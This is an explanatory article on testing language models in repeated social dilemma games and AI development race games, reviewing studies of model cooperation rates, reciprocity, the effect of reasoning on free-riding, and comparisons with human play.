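# Testing language models in social dilemma and AI race games: what their play shows, and how far it generalises

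## What is a social dilemma game, and why give one to a language model?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Two firms in a price war face one, and so do neighbours on a lake who each want to fertilise their garden and still swim in clean water. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, reduces the situation to a few moves and a table of payoffs. People have played these games in experiments since 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play one a hundred times in a row.

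Researchers have recently given the same games to language models, the AI systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models now deal with people and with other models, often over many exchanges, and a game is a controlled way to test whether they cooperate, with whom, and for how long. It is much harder to tell whether the results reflect the model itself or only the prompt it was given.

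### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward (R), and if both defect, each gets the punishment (P). If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff (T) and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (S). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and these payoffs are often set to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives player A's points, then player B's.

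| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A scores more by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

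All of this assumes that the player cares only about its own points. A player who wanted the largest combined total would always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. So a model that makes a single cooperative move may be giving weight to its partner's points, or it may have misread the table.

Reordering the four payoffs produces different games. Three of them matter here, and each comes from swapping one pair of neighbouring numbers.

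| Game | T | R | P | S | Best reply for a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Always defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Do what the partner does |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do the opposite of the partner |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Always defect, and both are better off for it |

The stag hunt is a problem of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each hunter gets 4 points for catching the stag together, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose the stag or the hare expects 2 points from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare, although both hunters would prefer to catch the stag together. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head for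 a collision. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome comes when neither does. Researchers usually count both games as social dilemmas, although defecting is not always in a player's self-interest in either game.

Deadlock is different because both players do better when both defect than when both cooperate. A tester who overlooked this would misread the cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which a player chose the cooperative move), since a rate of zero in Deadlock is good play for both players.

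The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose five players hold 10 points each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pot and splits the total equally among all five. A player who contributes 10 points gets back only 6 from that contribution. If all five contribute everything, each ends with 30, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, that one ends with 34 and the others with 24.

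### What repetition changes

In a one-shot game, the players meet only once, so nobody can respond to a defection. In a repeated game, players see earlier moves and can reward or punish them. How much this helps cooperation depends on how likely another round is.

Take the harshest partner, one who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that the game continues. Steady cooperation earns R now, R again with probability *p*, and so on, which sums to R / (1 − *p*). Defecting earns T once and P from then on, or T + *p*P / (1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when

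*p* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection is worth 14.

A known last round undoes this. Suppose both players know that the game has ten rounds. In round ten, neither has later rounds to protect, so each defects. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so each defects in round nine as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. By this reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, both players should defect from the start.

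In practice, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This need not be a mistake. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. A small doubt about any of this can make early cooperation the profitable choice. Early cooperation in a ten-round game is therefore weak evidence of unselfishness, and the last round is more informative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the last round to sort 25 models into types, and treats continued cooperation at the end as a sign that a model values cooperation for its own sake. That inference seems too quick without further checks, since a model that had been cooperating and ignored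 the round number would also cooperate at the end.

Four simple strategies serve as reference points for repeated play. Always cooperate and always defect are what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger is the harsh partner described above. Against a partner who never defects, three of the four look exactly alike, with a cooperation rate of 100%. It takes a defection to tell them apart. Here is how each responds to a partner who defects in round one and cooperates afterwards (C for cooperate, D for defect):

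| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | D | C | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited specialists to submit programs for computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It won the first tournament and a second with sixty-three entrants, but came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication some twenty years later. How well a strategy does depends on which strategies it plays against, and the same caution applies to any ranking of models by points.

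The labels also appear in what models write. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) examined messages in repeated prisoner's dilemmas between people and AI players. In one condition, the AI players explicitly stated tit-for-tat in 51.3% of cases and grim trigger in 17.2%, while 79.1% of the human cases contained no identifiable strategy. Players may not follow the strategies they state, so their messages have to be checked against their moves.

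### How a model plays

A language model takes in text and returns text, so an ordinary program has to run the game. Each round, the program builds a prompt from the rules, the history so far and a question. It then extracts a move from the model's answer, works out the points and adds the result to the history, which gives the model its information about earlier rounds. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for code that builds a model's prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the state. A game loop like this one is a very small harness.

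Akata, Schulz and colleagues set the early template for repeated games in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. They called the moves Option J and Option F, so that a loaded word like "defect" wouldn't influence the choice.

In round two of such a game, where J is the cooperative move, the model's prompt states that it is playing ten rounds with the same partner and lists the points for each of the four combinations of choices. If both choose J, for instance, each wins 8. The prompt also includes the result of round one, in which the model chose J, the partner chose F, and the model won nothing. It ends with a request for the model's choice, and the model answers F. Meanwhile, the program has sent the partner the same game from the partner's side, and the partner has answered J. The program gives the model 10 points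 and the partner 0, adds the round to both histories, and sends out the prompts for round three.

Small decisions in this loop can change the result. Akata and colleagues limited each answer to one token, in effect a single letter, which left the model no room to write out its reasoning before the move. They also set the model to return its most probable choice. They dropped several smaller open models that picked the first option listed more than 95% of the time, whichever option it was. If the cooperative move had always been listed first, those models would have appeared to cooperate almost every time.

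### What the early template found

The first version of Akata and colleagues' study (2023) covered only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version tested GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama 2 70B from Meta. The models played 1,224 ten-round games drawn from 144 types of two-player game, and then played against some scripted partners.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, and also with a copy of itself. Against a partner that defected once and then cooperated, it cooperated in round one and defected in the other nine, as the grim trigger strategy would. Akata and colleagues describe this play as unforgiving and selfish, which is partly fair, but their scripted partner never retaliated. GPT-4 earned 90 points against it, where tit-for-tat would have earned 74. The test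 therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was punishing the first defection or maximising its points. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which fits maximising points at least as well as punishment.

GPT-4 was also not following backward induction, which would have led it to defect against its own copy from the start. In further experiments, it did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, so the two considerations that matter most in the theory of repeated games apparently had little effect on its play.

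GPT-4 remained unforgiving across changes to the order of the options, their labels, the currency and the cover story, although two of the versions that paid in coins led to more joint cooperation. But it went back to cooperating when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, much as people become more forgiving when told the same thing.

GPT-4 did worse at a coordination game in which both players want to match but prefer different options. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. It could predict the alternation correctly from round five, but it began to alternate too only when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

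The developers have since replaced all five models, some of them several times, and many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The numbers are now out of date, but researchers still use the method and still check results against reworded prompts.

### Why use a game, and what it leaves out

A game lets the tester set exact incentives. If a model's play changes when only the temptation payoff has changed, the tester knows the cause, which is rarely possible with a transcript of real work. The tester can also repeat a game between models many times without recruiting or paying people. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, combined four games with five social settings and ran each combination 300 times on each of three models, for a total of 18,000 decisions. When Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4 against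 people, they had to recruit 195 participants and pay them an average of £11.41 an hour. Finally, the tester can compare a model's play with the game's equilibria, the classic strategies, and seventy-odd years of human play.

Social dilemma games sacrifice realism. The model can't use the points for anything, and it acts as if it wants them only in so far as its prompt and training make it do so. Real partners can bargain, complain, bring in a regulator or walk away. They are seldom equals, and they aren't given a payoff table.

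Deciding which payoff table fits a real situation is a large part of the problem. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tried to match 1,612 catalogued AI risks to six classic games. They associate races for more capable systems with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The model they used for sorting found real strategic interaction between several parties in only 604 of the risks, and those fitted three games each on average. If the same situation can fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a model's cooperation rate in either game is an unreliable guide to what it would do in that situation.

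### Four senses of "generalise"

A disposition is a tendency that stays with a model across situations and helps predict what it will do next. Anyone who says a game has revealed a disposition is claiming that the result generalises, and people mean at least four things by "generalises".

The most modest kind of generalisation is across framings of one game, where the payoffs stay fixed while the story, the labels or the number scale changes. If the model then plays differently, the framing influenced its choices. A stable player should ignore such changes, but it may well respond to being told that its partner makes mistakes, because that gives it a reason to act differently.

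Another kind of generalisation is across partners and games, for example from a copy of the model to a stranger, or from a prisoner's dilemma to an AI race game, in which players choose between slower, safe development and faster, risky development. A model can follow the same rule throughout while its cooperation rate changes. GPT-4 defected in none of its ten rounds against one partner and in nine of ten against another. Both results fit a single rule, grim trigger (cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect), which an average over partners would have hidden.

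Developers can change a model's behaviour in a game by rewarding it for how it plays. The model may have become more cooperative generally, or it may have learned which answer earns the reward in that format. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the model on tasks that were absent from its training.

The most demanding sense of generalisation is from games to working agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps on somebody's behalf. Such an agent has a much larger harness than a game loop, with its own instructions, memory and tools. Usually no prompt lists two options and their payoffs, so the agent may have to notice for itself that it is in a social dilemma, and a model that passes every written test could still fail to notice.

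## How much do language models cooperate in repeated dilemmas?

Models range from almost never cooperating in a repeated dilemma to cooperating in most rounds. In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University had 25 models from seven developers make 826,990 decisions in 38 games. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate, at 1.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 71.5%. The two rates are hard to compare because the models faced different partners, and an average over partners doesn't show how a model decides.

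### One battery, 25 models

Ten of the games count toward the cooperation rate. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three are public goods games, and the others involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, and a crowded bar. The remaining 28 games cover areas such as coordination, trust, bargaining, auctions and strategic depth, which is how many steps of "what will the others expect me to do?" a player works through. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt included the total number of rounds and the full history, and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. The program varied the letters between games and the order of the options between rounds, so a model that always picked the first option would score about 50%.

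Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing in each game. The other nine were frontier models, meaning the more capable ones their developers then offered. They played only the scripted strategies, with one trial of each pairing. A selection of the results:

| Model | Developer | Cooperation rate | 95% interval | Games |
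|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 63.8–79.3 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | 53.8–59.7 | 549 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56.2% | 47.3–65.1 | 61 |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% | 47.1–53.4 | 439 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% | 39.8–57.0 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.8% | 36.5–43.1 | 528 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 31.0% | 27.8–34.3 | 328 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% | 7.6–9.1 | 616 |
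| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 1.0–1.9 | 378 |

The same models differed much less in coordination, where their scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and in strategic depth, where they ran from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso concludes that models share a competence at strategy and differ in how sociable they are. The contrast looks real, but his headline figure, a 48-fold gap in cooperation, exaggerates it, because a ratio becomes very large when the smaller number is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated in 3% of its decisions, the gap would have been 24-fold, even though its play would have barely changed.

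Pooling ten games also makes it less clear what "cooperate" means. In the harshest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets nothing, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, so steady cooperation isn't the best joint outcome. In the bar game, going out is better than staying home only if fewer than 60% of the players go, and neither move is plainly the cooperative one.

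Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% of decisions for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose with each generation of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of decisions, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

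GPT-5 Mini defects about 94% of the time, nearly double GPT-4o Mini's rate of about 50%. Affonso mistakenly warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The underlying worry is still fair, because measuring one version's cooperation rate would have given little idea of what to expect from the next.

### What an average hides

Suppose a player meets two partners for ten rounds each, one who always cooperates and one who always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with the cooperator and once with the defector, for a cooperation rate of 55%. A player who ignores the partner and cooperates at random 55% of the time gets the same rate, but anyone can exploit that player by defecting throughout. Telling the two apart takes a breakdown by what the partner did last and by round:

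| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the cooperative models are reciprocators. They reward cooperation and almost always punish defection, a pattern that a cooperation rate of 71.5% would not reveal by itself. Models with similar average rates can also follow quite different policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral's Ministral 14B cooperated 39.8% and 37.5% of the time, but Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after the other player cooperated and 5.1% after it defected, compared with 48.3% and 24.1% for Ministral. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B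 cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

Affonso also sorts the reciprocators into types. He likens the Claude models to tit-for-tat and calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, close to grim trigger, because they cooperated after a defection less than 3% of the time. The two percentages aren't enough to establish that distinction, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after a defection, and the pooled figures don't isolate the later rounds in which the two strategies differ.

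The published response rates allow a rough check on the 48-fold gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 moved after the opening round, its partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31% for GPT-5 Nano. If every model's partners had cooperated half the time, the response rates imply that Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the opening round, GPT-4o Mini 43%, Haiku 37% and GPT-5 Nano between 1% and 2%. The gap between Opus and Haiku would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12, and the gap between Opus and GPT-4o Mini from 21 to 6.

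This correction is crude because partners respond to how the model plays. GPT-5 Nano's partners, for example, defected partly because it did. Still, the correction suggests that GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates with any partner, while much of the Claude frontier models' lead over cheaper models may come from having more cooperative partners. The frontier results also rest on only 56 to 90 games per model. A better comparison would give every model the same partners, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) does, with four scripted strategies and 30 runs per condition.

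The same split in the design weakens Affonso's finding that models which cooperate more in dilemmas do not bargain more softly. In the bargaining game, each player demands a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Average demands against other models ranged from 32% to 51%, whatever the model's cooperation rate. Affonso gives the example of a model that cooperates 70% of the time, but only the four Claude frontier models came near that rate, and they never played against other models. The finding therefore covers cooperation rates only up to 56.8%, the rate of Gemini 3 Flash. Within that range, it is a good reason to be cautious about inferring how an agent will negotiate from how it plays the prisoner's dilemma.

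### The last round

Three of Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated in 56% to 59% of last rounds. Affonso reports that people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of its ninth rounds and in none of its tenth. Affonso supports reading the Claude result as cooperation for its own sake, a "terminal value", by pointing out that the three Claude models' written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit to the end.

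The figures are equally consistent with a model that ignores the round number, since Claude Opus 4.6 played round ten almost exactly as it had played round nine. Affonso concedes that he can't rule out that the models are just not inclined to apply backward induction. The Claude models also differed from one another, as Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate almost halved in the last round.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the pattern in a separate experiment, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, in which models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while scoring higher than it did. The researchers also told the model whether its partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation,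 and showed it a picture of the partner's face after each round.

With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the final round of every game, while GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the final round when its partner had a good reputation, which is inconsistent with Affonso's games, where Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the final round. Against extortionate partners, the models, including Claude, generally defected in the final round.

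As a control, De Melo and colleagues included a harmony game, in which cooperating pays a player more whatever the partner does, so even a purely selfish player should cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated every time, so it is unlikely that misreading the payoffs explains its cooperation in last rounds. It is still unclear whether the model had registered that no more rounds would follow. One way to find out would be to ask it, before its last move, whether the partner will get a chance to respond.

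### Recognising a strategy from the moves

To characterise a model's strategy, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compares the model's sequence of moves with those that scripted strategies would have produced against the same opponent. In the made-up game below, the partner defects twice in five rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | D | C | C | D | C | |
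| Model | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | D | 4 of 5 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 4 of 5 |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | 2 of 5 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | 1 of 5 |

The model could be playing tit-for-tat and have forgiven one defection, or it could be an unconditional cooperator that defected once. Longer games and partners who defect at different moments help distinguish these explanations.

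Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used a trained classifier to identify the models' strategies. They generated artificial games from always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. They ran some of these games with a 5% error rate to mimic the inconsistency of language models. They then trained several kinds of classifier to identify the strategy behind each sequence of moves, and applied the best one to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

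This kind of classifier can assign only the labels it has learned. Grim trigger was not among the four, so the classifier would have mislabelled play like GPT-4's in Akata and colleagues' games, or labelled it with low confidence. Huynh and colleagues sensibly set low-confidence cases aside for separate study. They call the label a "behavioural intention", by which they mean only a rule for choosing the next move from the history of play, and they say that it implies no goal inside the model.

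### Among the classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which scripted strategies competed alongside language models, instead of serving as fixed test conditions as they usually do. Most tournaments included ten scripted strategies and one model each from OpenAI and Google. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the types of player that had scored above average gained copies while the others lost them. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which was given in the prompt.

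The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold for steady cooperation was a 50% chance that the game would continue. The game was above that threshold when its chance of ending was 10% or 25%, and below it when the chance was 75%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated accordingly, at rates of 85.2%, 76.8% and 2.2% as the chance of ending rose. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were 87.6%, 87.1% and 95.7%. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. One of GPT-4o mini's written reasons for cooperating mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, but also that cooperation might foster trust if it continued.

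Payne and Alloui-Cros see persistent "strategic fingerprints", with Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's trusting. Affonso tested the same two models and found the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating 28.5% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3%. The order reversed in the next generation of small models, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Any fingerprint is therefore specific to a model version rather than to a company.

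Even the same version of a model behaved differently among different players. After a partner had exploited it, GPT-4o mini still cooperated 15.5% of the time among the scripted strategies, and 47.3% of the time in a tournament where most of the other players were language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of this difference could be chance.

The level of cooperation differed even more between the two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time in the 10% tournament and 28.5% in Affonso's battery. The tournament had an uncertain ending, only one kind of dilemma, different partners and a prompt with instructions to maximise total score. Any of these might explain the difference.

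Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested models against 240 classic strategies and concluded that the models do as well as the best of them, or better. This evidence is weaker than the number of strategies suggests, because the paper doesn't name the models and bases part of its case on counting wins. Counting wins is an odd way to measure success in this game, because tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments even though it can never outscore its partner in a match. It won by earning high scores in matches that were draws or close to it.

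The paper also contradicts itself on whether models or people adapt faster when a partner changes strategy. In its results table, the AI player takes 3.7 rounds to adapt and people take 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. Only ten people took part, which is too few to settle the question even if the paper were consistent.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, argue that this makes them less cooperative. They first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players, each holding 100 points. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from that contribution. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when simply asked to choose, but in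 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer cut cooperation by a similar amount.

They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, in six one-shot games with 100 trials each. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in two of the games:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
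|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google also punished less. In one game, a player could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had taken points from a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59. Economists treat such punishment as a contribution to the group, since the punisher gives up points and everyone benefits from the deterrent. Results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed, and their reasoning models punished more in this game.

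Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth of what all-GPT-4o groups earned. In evenly mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less.

Part of the table is in doubt because cooperating and punishing were each always labelled Option A and listed first. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of the 400 decisions that had this format. In Affonso's battery, where the labels and their order varied, it cooperated only 8.3% of the time. Some of the apparent sharp drop in cooperation from Gemini 2.0 Flash to its reasoning counterpart may therefore arise because the reasoning model is less prone to pick the first option. This objection does not apply to GPT-4o, which chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials of another punishment game.

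*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, and the benchmark CoopEval likewise found defection in one-shot dilemmas. In repeated two-player games, however, Affonso's battery found that reasoning made little difference. It includes three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models that faced the same mix of partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. Kumar and colleagues also found no effect from thinking variants.

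De Melo and colleagues ran the same experiment on two generations of models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and its reasoning successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 56.7%. GPT-4o cooperated 42.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%. The newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners but only 17.7% with extortionate ones. In the harmony game, they always cooperated, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time and lost points for no benefit. De Melo and colleagues caution that the generations differ in training data, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning, and only the newer models had to explain every move.

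These results fit together if reasoning mainly makes a model follow the incentives it faces. Those incentives favour defection in a one-shot dilemma, but they favour cooperation with a partner who reciprocates over many rounds, and always favour it in the harmony game. On this account, the claim that reasoning makes models selfish is true of one-off encounters but misleading about long relationships. Li and Shirado's ten-round groups can also fit this explanation, even though they played repeatedly, because the researchers didn't tell the models beforehand that the game would repeat, and a member of a group of four can't withhold cooperation from a free-rider without also withholding it from the others.

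The account doesn't cover every case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot dilemmas even with extended thinking, although the prompt left open whether the players would meet again. GPT-5 Nano defected against partners who would have rewarded it for cooperating.

The newest models covered here are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which de Melo and colleagues tested, and a few of about the same age that Affonso tested. Their developers have since replaced them, and comparable results for models released since mid-2026 are hard to find.

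### Compared with people

People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, and contribute a similar share of their money in public goods games. Some models cooperate more than this and others less. But the models played ten rounds rather than one, often with partners who reciprocated, so the comparison can't show that a model is nicer than people.

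De Melo and colleagues had a better basis for comparison, because people had already played the same 20-round game. The models responded to the same cues as people, but far more uniformly. On a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the variation in play the partner's strategy explained, Claude 3.5 scored 0.957 and people scored 0.183. Repeated runs of one model resemble one person answering again and again, so they vary less than the play of many different people.

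*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that models cooperate like people. In a 2014 experiment, more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games drawn from a set of 121 with different payoffs, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games. The researchers gave the same games to three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the human pattern across all the games. It cooperated 40.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.0% for people. Mistral 7B cooperated much more, at 72.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium.

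How closely Llama's play resembled people's depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they simply asked for a choice, cooperation looked almost random across the games. The human pattern emerged in stages, as they asked for longer answers, guided the model through steps of reasoning, and finally used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. These steps may have removed noise and revealed what the model had learned about people, or the match may only reflect the researchers having tried four procedures. Comparing the model's predictions with human play in new games would help to decide between these explanations, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for some games that people have yet to play.

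Even a model that perfectly matched people's average behaviour might not resemble any particular type of player. The Barcelona players fell into distinct types. About 30% seemed to care most about beating the other player, for example, and 17% cooperated whatever the payoffs.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to 100 rounds with five families of open models. Its prompt describes the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", so a human-like result would partly measure how well the model plays that role.

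## How is an AI development race turned into a game?

In an AI race game, players earn points and advance in a race. Each round, they choose Safe, which is slower, or Unsafe, which is faster but raises the chance of losing everything. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a large prize. The two-player version that researchers now give to language models comes from an experiment with people, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Its rules build on earlier mathematical models.

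### From one decision to many rounds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, disaster follows and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

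Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety *s* by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win. With *n* teams, the cut also adds the same amount of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Information also makes disaster more likely in this model. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50% to about 67%.

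Each team in that model decides only once, so no team can react to a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Unsafe teams move faster and save the cost of safety work, but they risk a setback that wipes out their own earnings, and this risk grows with their share of Unsafe moves. A team can also play tit-for-tat, with Safe as the cooperative move.

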